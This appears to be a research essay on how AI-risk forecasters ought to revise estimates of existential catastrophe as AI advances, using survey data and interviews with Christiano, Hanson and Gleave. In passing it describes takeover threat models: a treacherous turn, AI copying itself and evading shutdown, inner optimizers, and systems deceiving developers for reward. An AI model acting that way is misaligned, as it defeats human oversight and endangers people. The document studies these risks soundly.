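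They illustrate this with a skeptic who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% and gives an event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 0.41%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these two estimates average to her original 1%, as the law of total probability requires. Learning whether the event happens would be about a tenth as informative to her as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of the skeptics, some question on the list was roughly this informative.

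The researchers measured changes on a logarithmic scale because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But a very low estimate still limits how much a forecaster can expect to learn. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't, without contradicting herself, give more than a 10% chance to any development that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

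The table shows the skeptics' median answers for some of the events. Participants gave the probabilities in the first two columns of numbers, and the researchers calculated the last column from each person's answers.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance it happens | Existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
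| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| The computing power needed to match the best AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in one year, by 2070 | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
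| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild" | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

Most advances in ability would barely have changed the median skeptic's risk estimate. Even AI that wrote and released other AI systems would only have doubled it, while evidence that AI could survive on its own and resist shutdown would have multiplied it by ten. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments that capable AI would seek power, so an advance in mathematics or coding gave them little evidence about whether AI would do so.

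The two deadly events would have multiplied the estimate by 13, the largest increase in the table. The skeptics had argued that AI was unlikely to do serious harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of harm. A second, larger disaster would undermine both reasons and also be direct evidence of danger, so the increase can't be attributed to the loss of any one reason.

Value of information helps people decide which questions to watch, but it isn't a good standard for judging how they respond to the answers. The deadly events ranked low on this measure for the skeptics because they seemed so unlikely. If those events happened, the low ranking would not justify a skeptic's staying at 0.1%. She would have to explain why she no longer accepted her own conditional forecast of 1.3%.

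The question with the highest value of information for the skeptics was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably treat such a shift as a sign of surprising new information. That is reasonable for one person, but if superforecasters all wait for one another to update, they may respond too slowly to what each has learned separately.

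Participants could also make the conditional forecasts in two ways: by imagining that one event changed and everything else stayed the same, or by considering everything the event would reveal about the world. Most seem to have done the second. Their answers are therefore suitable for judging how they should respond to news, but don't measure the strength of a single reason.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants would think if several of the events happened together. A skeptic might be unconcerned by an advance in coding or robotics alone, but alarmed if both happened along with a sudden fall in computing costs. The small changes in the table therefore don't show that she could reasonably ignore a long run of surprises.

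### How much of the optimism depended on speed?

We can use logarithms to compare the contribution of speed across these groups, as in the earlier example of an optimist adding up her reasons. We assume that catastrophe would be certain without any reasons for optimism, so an estimate of 1% is a reduction of two factors of ten. The last column of this table gives the share of the total reduction that disappears when forecasters suppose AI advances quickly.

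| Forecasters and outcome | Current estimate | Estimate given fast progress | Factor | Share of the reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 1%, given AGI by 2070 | 4.4 | 24% |
| 2022 domain experts: extinction by 2100 | 2% | 6%, given AGI by 2070 | 3 | 28% |
| 2026 expert panel: over 10% of people die, by 2050 | 2% | 5%, given rapid progress to 2030 | 2.5 | 23% |
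| 2023 skeptics: existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% | 0.5%, given 15% growth by 2070 | 5 | 23% |

In each case, speed accounts for about a quarter of the reduction. If the risk without any reasons for optimism were 50% instead of 100%, the shares would be between 26% and 34%. The agreement is probably partly luck, because the outcomes, dates and definitions of fast progress all differ. But no group's median resembles Ben's estimate, which would have jumped to at least 30%. The belief that AI will advance slowly or arrive late was a substantial reason for the forecasters' optimism, but their optimism did not depend on it alone.

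These factors also give a rough standard for judging revisions. If we take the superforecasters' answers to the follow-up question at face value, a forecaster with their median views who became convinced that AGI would arrive by 2070 should have at least quadrupled her estimate of extinction risk, to about 1%. She did not need to raise it to 10% unless she had also changed her mind about something else.

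### What a median can hide

This standard may not fit any particular person. Suppose that five forecasters each put the risk at 1%. If they learned that human-level AI was near, three would say 2% and two would say 30%. The group's median would rise to only 2%, which looks like the response of people with several reasons for optimism. But for two of the five, that one discovery would defeat the case for optimism, and they should raise their estimates 30-fold.

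The 2023 skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.10% if the world economy didn't grow by 15% in any year before 2070, and five times higher, 0.50%, if it did. Comparing these medians is misleading, because only five of the 11 skeptics thought that such growth would raise the risk. Four thought it would make no difference and two thought it would lower the risk, so the median of their individual changes was zero.

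Participants had sensible reasons to disagree about whether explosive growth should raise or lower their estimates of AI risk. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, since they had put it to such profitable use.

In the row about lethal technology, both conditional estimates, 0.75% and 0.19%, are higher than the skeptics' overall median of 0.12%. No individual could consistently hold all three estimates, because her overall estimate would have to lie between the two conditional ones. The medians can follow this pattern because they come from different people.

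Individual skeptics also differed in how they would respond to the same evidence. The median skeptic's estimate would have risen tenfold if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. But a skeptic whom the researchers call Blake gave this finding a 15% chance, and would have moved only from 0.20% to 0.22% in response. James pointed out that the abilities might be barely good enough to count, and that the discovery would lead people to work harder on safety. The skeptics' estimates also varied at the start of the project, from 0.0000001% to 3%.

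Differences of this kind are common in forecasts about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. To find the people like Ben, we would have to divide each person's estimate given rapid progress by their current estimate, and then look at the spread of the ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach for a different question in 2026, when it calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% if progress was slow and 67% if it was rapid.

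## Did forecasters' estimates move as their own numbers implied?

If a superforecaster held the median views of 2022 and has since accepted current forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, her estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 should have nearly tripled, from 0.225% to about 0.64%. We can't check whether the real superforecasters raised their estimates this much, because no new answers from them to the same question are public. The closest available evidence is a similar question put to a different panel in 2026 and a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016.

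### How large was the surprise?

In 2022 the tournament's forecasters predicted how well AI would do on several tests over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
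|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other new technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Since the forecasters did not underestimate new technology generally, their misses on AI count against their view of AI in particular.

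How much the four results should change a forecaster's mind depends on how independent they are. Each was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Suppose a superforecaster had thought her own group's picture of AI progress nine times as likely to be right as the experts'. If the four results were independent, together they would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' picture by about 65, and she should now be 88% sure that it was the better one. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, three times as likely on the experts' picture, she should be only 25% sure. The right figure is presumably somewhere between 25% and 88%, but she can't work it out just by counting benchmarks.

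Another surprise came later, in November 2026, with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Between August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems, only one of which had been solved by then. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Victoria Bazir's summary of the panel's forecasts puts the chance by 2030 at 20%. If we spread that 20% evenly over the period, only about five percentage points fall before the end of November 2026.

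People who already expected rapid progress had fewer surprises, and some of their forecasts were too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 from an AI Digest survey. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and on one of very hard mathematics. It was too high on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests AI on real software faults (88%, against the actual 80.9%). They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

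Other forecasts in the survey were too low. AI scored 82% on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, where the median forecast was 62%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at a rate of $30.4 billion a year, almost double the $16 billion forecast. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which the forecasters had given a 30% chance.

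The news in 2025 was mixed for these forecasters, and Epoch AI doubts that the group as a whole should learn much from having guessed too high on software. A pessimist could reasonably have kept her estimate after a year that should have changed an optimist's.

A high test score should not move every optimist's date for human-level AI equally. Some expect it late because they think AI will improve slowly. Others expect AI to do well on tests but think tests are a poor guide to what it can do at work. High scores contradict the first view but barely affect the second. This may be why the forecasters in the survey who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it sooner.

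### How far did the dates move?

Just after the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070. In 2026, the median member of LEAP put the chance at roughly 60%.

The later figure has to be calculated. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80% and, assuming this happens, gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The chance by 2065 is therefore 75% of 80%, or 60%, and the chance by 2070 must be slightly higher. The superforecasters on the panel also said 80%, with a median date of 2047, so 60% is probably a fair figure for them too.

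Some of the rise from 13% to 60% comes from a less demanding definition. The 2022 definition mainly described AI that could replace human labour of every kind. The 2026 definition covers only non-physical work, so a system that cannot do manual labour might meet it. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

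The 13% was also an unreliable baseline. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares it with superforecasters' answers during the tournament itself, when they were asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median probability was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% for 2070, three times the 13%. Answers within the follow-up survey conflicted in a similar way. About 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

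A cleaner comparison comes from the 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later. They used a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, closing roughly half of the gap between the two groups. We would expect this if they had underestimated AI more than the experts had.

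Most individuals changed their answers very little. On the second occasion, 74% were within one point of their first answer, while 15% had gone up and 11% had gone down by more than that. A high impact rating also does not imply a high estimate of risk. An optimist can expect AI to change nearly everything about daily life, as electricity did, without threatening to kill a tenth of humanity.

### What revision do the 2022 answers imply?

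The superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% overall, and they put extinction at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. With a 13% chance of AGI by then, those futures contributed 13% of 1%, or 0.13 percentage points. The other 0.095 points came from the remaining 87% of futures, so the risk in them was about 0.11%. If the chance of AGI by 2070 rises to 60%, and the risk within each case stays the same, Jeffrey's rule gives

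new estimate = 60% × 1% + 40% × 0.11% = 0.64%

The new estimate is 2.9 times the old one. Certainty about AGI by 2070 would quadruple the old estimate, but AGI by then is still far from certain. The tournament's AI experts gave an estimate of 2% overall, 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 20% chance that it does. By the same calculation, their overall estimate should double to 4%.

We can see which inputs matter by changing them one at a time.

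| Inputs | Superforecasters' implied estimate | Multiple of 0.225% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64% | 2.9 |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 rises only to 40% | 0.47% | 2.1 |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 rises to 80% | 0.82% | 3.7 |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 was 20% to begin with, not 13% | 0.61% | 2.7 |
| Risk given AGI by 2070 rises to 2%, because AGI comes decades earlier than expected | 1.24% | 5.5 |

The implied rise depends heavily on the risk given AGI and hardly at all on the starting chance. The risk given AGI is also the input most likely to have changed. A superforecaster who gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 probably imagined it arriving, if at all, near the end of that period. The LEAP superforecasters' median date of 2047 would leave 53 years for something to go wrong before 2100. But if some respondents counted other causes of extinction in their 1%, the implied rise should be smaller.

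The estimates also limit the starting probability of AGI by 2070. If extinction is 1% likely given AGI by 2070, and 0.225% likely overall, then AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5% likely, since 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. The 42% suggested by the Bostrom question is well above this limit. A superforecaster who believed the 42% should have put extinction at 0.42% or more in 2022. For her, much of the rise to 0.64% would be a correction she should have made before any surprising progress in AI.

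All of this treats the medians as one person's beliefs, although, as with the 2023 skeptics, medians can conflict when no individual's answers do. But some individual forecasters also seem to have contradicted themselves. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a median 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so its probability can't be lower. If the same 78 people answered both questions, at least some of them must have given the later deadline a lower probability, because otherwise its median would have been at least as high.

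These answers support the claim that a superforecaster with typical views should have raised her estimate by a factor of between two and six, but they are too rough to support a figure as precise as 0.64%. If she still says 0.2%, she should be able to name something reassuring she has learned since 2022, and if she says 5%, she must have changed her mind about something besides the date of AGI.

### Has anyone asked about the risk again?

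LEAP's 2026 question about AI killing more than 10% of people was almost the same as one in the tournament. The tournament's AI experts put the risk at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The LEAP experts put it at 2% by 2050 overall. Even assuming rapid progress, they put it at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

So experts in 2026 who were asked to suppose rapid progress were no more worried than experts in 2022 who weren't. This is more likely to be because the two groups differed from the start than because experts became calmer as AI improved. The tournament's figures come from about 30 AI specialists, while LEAP recruits economists, company staff and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Profession may not be the difference that matters, though, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic disagreement between those kinds of expert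 in LEAP's first three surveys. Since the two groups were made up of different people, we can't tell from comparing them whether anyone changed their mind.

The superforecasters gave the lowest estimates. Their answer in 2022 was 2.13% by 2100, but the institute's account of the 2026 survey gives no median for them on this question. Nobody has yet asked the same people again in the same words and compared each person's new answer with the one their own conditional forecasts implied, so the test is incomplete.

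The average LEAP expert predicted that 28% of the panel would choose the description of slow progress at the end of 2030, and that 23% would choose rapid. These are predicted shares of the panel, so the 28% is not strictly the chance of slow progress, and the two figures should not be used as weights to fill part of the gap by averaging the experts' answers for the two scenarios. Someone who felt sure that exactly a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 25%, while seeing no chance that most panelists would choose it. *Introducing LEAP* at first presented these shares as probabilities, and readers thanked the institute in the comments for correcting this.

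### Why did AI researchers' estimates stay at 5%?

AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Shah in 2019, has surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines and risks since 2016. In 2022, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In 2023, they gave the same chance for 2047, 13 years sooner. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it was also 5% in 2016, and the questions have been almost identical each time.

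Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes the survey's question about bad outcomes, which tells respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point but sets no deadline. The answers therefore already exclude any doubt about whether or when such machines will arrive, so news about the date can't raise them by reducing that doubt. This large group could have become more worried on learning that human-level AI was much nearer without changing their answers. When Ben's underlying risk was 30%, losing confidence that human-level AI was far off raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2100 from 0.3% to 24%, but he would have answered 30% in this survey both before and after.

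An earlier date can still affect the answer by leaving less time to prepare, but the effect may be too small to see. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 7% if human-level AI arrives before 2047 and at 3% if it arrives later. She gives the earlier arrival a 38% chance in 2022 and a 50% chance in 2023. Her overall estimate rises from 4.5% to 5%, and if she rounds her answers, she will report 5% both times.

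A median can also miss changes that people do report, when many of them give the same answer. AI Impacts notes that the 47.5th percentile answer in 2023 was 5%, the same as the median. So at least one respondent in 40 could have moved from below 5% to above it since the previous survey without shifting the median. The two surveys also had mostly different respondents. The 2022 survey had 738, drawn from authors at two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778, drawn from six conferences and journals.

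A stable 5% is therefore equally compatible with researchers who updated correctly and researchers who never connected the two questions. Those who think the danger depends heavily on how long society has to prepare should have moved their estimates more than the researcher in the example, but the published medians can't show whether they did.

AI Impacts ran a newer survey in December 2024 and released it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis brought the date forward by another five years, to 2042. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

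This time the estimate moved more than the date seems to justify. Losing five years of preparation would double the risk only if having those years would have halved it. The researchers may have learned something else that alarmed them during 2024, but the doubling may also exaggerate how much their views changed. The survey asked about extinction and loss of power in three slightly different ways, and one of the three already had a median of 10% in 2023. When Portfolio combines the three versions for 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had answered slightly lower, the combined median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps back to the next popular answer below it.

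The dates also depend on the wording. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks. A researcher who thought about danger in terms of occupations might not regard human-level AI as close. The survey is the newest of AI researchers, but its answers predate the Olympiad result of July 2025, so it can't show how they responded to the largest surprises.

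### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The forecasters who predicted best in the short run didn't agree about the long-run danger. If they had, we could give their estimates more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasters on the 38 questions with known answers and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-run views deserve more trust.

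This means an optimist can't say that the best forecasters have looked at AI risk and found it small, because the best forecasters in this group were no more optimistic than the worst. It also means a pessimist can't say that the optimists have proved to be bad forecasters.

The finding is weaker evidence that accuracy and judgment about AI risk are unrelated in general. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and climate technology as well as AI. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. A person could score well on such questions by expecting very little to happen, so a good score is almost no evidence of whether she would recognise that something new was approaching.

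The correlation compares different people's estimates in 2022, so it also doesn't show how one person should revise her estimate when one of her beliefs changes. The calculation from the superforecasters' medians addresses that question. A superforecaster who gave a 2% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 still has to reconsider whatever part of her low estimate depended on AI improving slowly, even if she was the most accurate forecaster on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

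The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' picture of AI progress by nine to one, more than twice as strongly as the Olympiad result did, but if he doesn't, it will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' picture, favouring it by only 99 to 91.

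## Did optimists who gave several reasons move as those reasons implied?

Medians can't show whether a particular optimist revised her estimate consistently. Interviews and essays are more useful because they record reasons as well as conclusions. In August and September 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave for the same series as Shah. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view of AI as normal technology in April 2025. For each position, we can ask which reasons later events weakened, how much difference that should make, and what the same people have said since.

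### Christiano's saving throws

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning language models until he left in 2021. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists first among his reasons for optimism a low prior that any given problem reduces the expected value of the future by 10%. A hundred such problems would leave only about 1/40,000 of that value, so there can't be many if the future is worth much.

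Christiano then considered two arguments for doom, which Shah summarised. One was that a dangerous AI system might behave well until it could take over (a "treacherous turn"), so nobody could tell it from a safe one in time. The other was that nobody has a clear enough concept of "doing the right thing" to select systems that do it. But he saw several "saving throws", or ways the arguments might fail. There might be no problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. He estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by people concerned with the long-term future could cut the loss to 5%.

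Saving throws work like Ana's safeguards. If there were only these three, equally strong and independent, each would have a 46% chance of failing, and the failure of one would raise the loss from 10% to 22%. But Christiano thought that the failure of one could strengthen another. If researchers found that nobody could make such systems safe, people would be more likely to agree not to build them. If this discovery cut the chance that coordination fails from 46% to 35%, the loss would rise only to 16%. Ana's estimate was too low because her safeguards tended to fail together, but the dependence between Christiano's saving throws would make the failure of one less serious.

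Fortune (2023) reported that Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at about 50-50. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down his estimates and shows that the larger figure covers much more than AI systems turning on people. The difference between that figure and his 10% from 2019 therefore does not mean he had become five times as worried.

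| Part of Christiano's 2023 estimate | Probability | Does the 2019 figure cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% | Yes, this is the closest match |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that do | 7% | Probably not |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% | No |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No |
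| Total | 46% | |

The second row is doubtful because Christiano had a narrower aim in 2019 than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted only to leave the next generation of AI systems in at least as good a position as people are in now. The MIRI researchers also wanted to be sure that AI systems would build safe successors.

Even the 10% and the 15% measure different things. The 10% is a share of expected value and the 15% is a probability, and these can differ greatly if some possible worlds are more fragile than others. Suppose our world is equally likely to be robust or fragile. If it is robust, AI has a 5% chance of destroying a future worth 100 units. If it is fragile, AI has a 60% chance of destroying the future, but so many other things can go wrong that the future is worth only 10 units on average before we count AI. The probability that AI destroys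 the future is then 32.5%. But because AI is more dangerous in the fragile world, where the future is worth less, it reduces the expected value only from 55 units to 49.5, a loss of 10%.

Readers of Shah's summary disagreed about how reassuring this was. One defended the weighting as a guide to action, since people's choices matter most in worlds where the future can still go well. Another compared it to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the remaining expected value lies in the few cases with a net, but the person will almost certainly die.

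We therefore can't tell whether Christiano became more worried. His 15% in 2023 is a rise if the 10% loss of value he gave in 2019 corresponded to a 10% probability, but a fall if it corresponded to 32.5%, as in the example. The 2019 figure also left out the extra effort that he thought could halve the loss, while the 2023 figures include all the efforts he expected. He also warned in 2023 that he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

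In replies to readers that year, he put the chance that AI systems built by people would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. So those efforts had a removal factor of 3.3. He went no higher than 50% because he had seen no persuasive argument that AI systems would take over by default. Someone who found such an argument should double the 15% to 30%, if the efforts would still reduce the risk by the same factor. Christiano similarly said that a reader who was confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

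News about timing should affect these numbers much less, because most of them describe what happens after somebody builds powerful AI. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives Christiano's 2023 estimates of when it will arrive as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If these refer to the same milestone as his 46% figure, his estimates imply about an 18% chance (40% of 46%) that powerful AI would arrive by 2040 and humanity would ruin its future within ten years of its arrival. If he became certain that it would arrive by 2040, the 18% should rise to 46%, but the 46% should rise only if an earlier date leaves people less prepared.

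In 2019 Christiano expected to change his mind mainly because of evidence from more capable AI systems, such as a treacherous turn that fell short of catastrophe. In 2023 he still considered it an open question whether AI systems would deceive people in this way. His figures came before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so they can't be used to judge how he responded to the largest surprises.

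### Which of Hanson's reasons survive fast progress?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued mainly about how much effort AI risk deserved. He thought a hundred people working on it would probably be enough for now, and he compared building a research field so early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the interviewers asked how likely AI was to pose a significant risk of harm without extra safety work. He gave no number and talked about the danger of crying wolf. We therefore have no 2019 estimate to revise, but we can ask which of his reasons still hold.

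Hanson's belief that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, has fared worst. He had projected the date from what AI researchers said about progress in their own specialities over the previous 20 years. He trusted this more than surveys that asked directly for a date, because people gave much later dates for the loss of most jobs than for machines that could do almost everything. The December 2024 survey still shows this gap between tasks and occupations, so Hanson could still distrust the earlier date. But survey wording can't explain why AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. He also acknowledged that past experience would stop being a good guide if the field's tools and problems changed.

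Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought these long timelines explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI risk over how much attention it deserved. Hanson held that people should build a research field only shortly before they need it. If human-level AI is decades away rather than centuries, his rule implies that they should build the field much sooner than he thought.

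Hanson's belief that AI progress is incremental has held up better. He called progress "lumpy" if a few big discoveries account for most of it, and he thought that AI advances through many small improvements, as other technologies do. Small improvements can add up quickly, so fast progress doesn't refute him. He pointed out that the Go-playing program AlphaGo seemed to be ahead of the trend over time, but not after accounting for its computing power. He said he would be influenced by a big discovery, such as a design that made one system a hundred times better than its rivals.

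However, Hanson also used incremental progress to argue that human-level AI was very unlikely to arrive soon, and that argument depends on how far away such AI is. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If it requires a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%. If it requires thousands of small advances, the wait will be within perhaps 10% of 200 years, and the chance of it arriving next year is almost zero. Incremental progress makes the date more predictable, but not later. If human-level AI is actually 20 years away, the same argument implies that it will arrive in 18 to 22 years.

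A third reason came from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests, as a manager might when acting for shareholders. Hanson read Christiano as arguing that very intelligent AI would make this problem disastrous, and replied that economists don't find the problem to be worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano answered that he hadn't been describing a principal-agent problem. Shah summarised Hanson's view as a claim that the losses tend to be bounded, which he thought "seems crazy" for perfectly rational agents.

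This third reason doesn't depend on a date, so early arrival doesn't weaken it. Its weakness is that managers and lawyers live under laws that the people they work for can usually enforce, so a limit on the harm they do may not apply to an AI system that can escape enforcement.

Hanson also doubted that AI was unusual in threatening what people value. Each generation has had to accept that it couldn't control how its descendants' values changed, and he thought our descendants might not keep our values even if they were human. Like the last premise of Carlsmith's argument, this is partly a judgment about what counts as a catastrophe, so it depends little on how fast AI progresses.

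In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson later put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1%. That estimate excludes a gradual loss of control, and Hanson already thought in 2019 that other people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff. He could give the same estimate whether he expected human-level AI in 20 years or 200, so we can't tell from it whether he has revised his timeline, the belief that recent progress most undermines.

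### What Gleave said would worry him

Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in advance what would change his mind. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he would be more worried if he saw more of an arms race, heard more solid arguments for AI risk, or saw evidence of inner optimizers. An inner optimizer is a trained system that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Evidence that AGI was further away would reassure him. He wasn't sure how he would respond to a major accident, because it would suggest the technical problem was harder but would also draw more attention to it.

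He also said roughly how much each reason contributed to his optimism. Doubts about the arguments for AI risk contributed 40%, expecting AI researchers to solve safety problems in the ordinary course of their work contributed 20%, and their growing interest as the problems came closer contributed about 20%. Another 10% came from doubting what he called MIRI's version of the problem, in which any system that people don't design from mathematical principles will be unsafe.

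These weights are a poor guide to how far his estimate should move. Gleave gave MIRI's version a 10% chance of being true, and said that if it was, there was probably nothing anyone could do. He gave a 20–30% chance that safety would need almost no special work, and left 60–70% for everything in between. Suppose catastrophe is certain in MIRI's version, 10% likely in the middle cases and impossible in the easiest, which makes his overall risk about 16%. If evidence of inner optimizers tripled the chance of MIRI's version to 30%, his estimate would more than double to about 35%, even though the undermined reason supplied only a tenth of his optimism.

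Gleave gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI, if built, would pose "a significant risk of harm" without extra safety work. This is not a 60–70% chance of catastrophe, since he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even without a separate group of safety researchers. He thought extra work could at best lower the figure to 10–20%, which fits his view that there was a 10% chance of a problem nobody could solve.

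Of the developments Gleave mentioned, timing is the easiest to check. In 2019 he thought deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was slowing down. He gave only a 10–20% chance that small changes to current techniques would produce AGI. He also thought those techniques were especially hard to analyse, so some other approach would probably be safer. Since then, deep learning has produced most of the progress in AI, and forecasters now expect AGI sooner. Gleave's statements imply that both changes should have made him more worried.

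Race dynamics are harder to judge because he set no threshold. In 2019 he was already sad that people were promoting the idea of an AI arms race between the United States and China for political reasons, when there seemed to be little direct competition. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar argument for racing, warning that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, reports that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. The warning and the contracts are both signs of growing military interest in AI, but an observer who already expected a race would learn little from them.

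Inner optimizers are the hardest of the three to check. A model such as o1 works through possible answers before choosing one, which might count as optimizing, but people who worry about inner optimizers mainly fear unintended goals. An AI system that deceives its developers is closer to that fear. But it may have learned only that deception earns a high score on the task, as Shah has suggested, and have no lasting goal beyond that. Gleave conceded that he might be asking for evidence that can't be provided, because the problem is supposed to appear only in very advanced systems. Anyone who makes such a commitment now would do better to specify a test and result.

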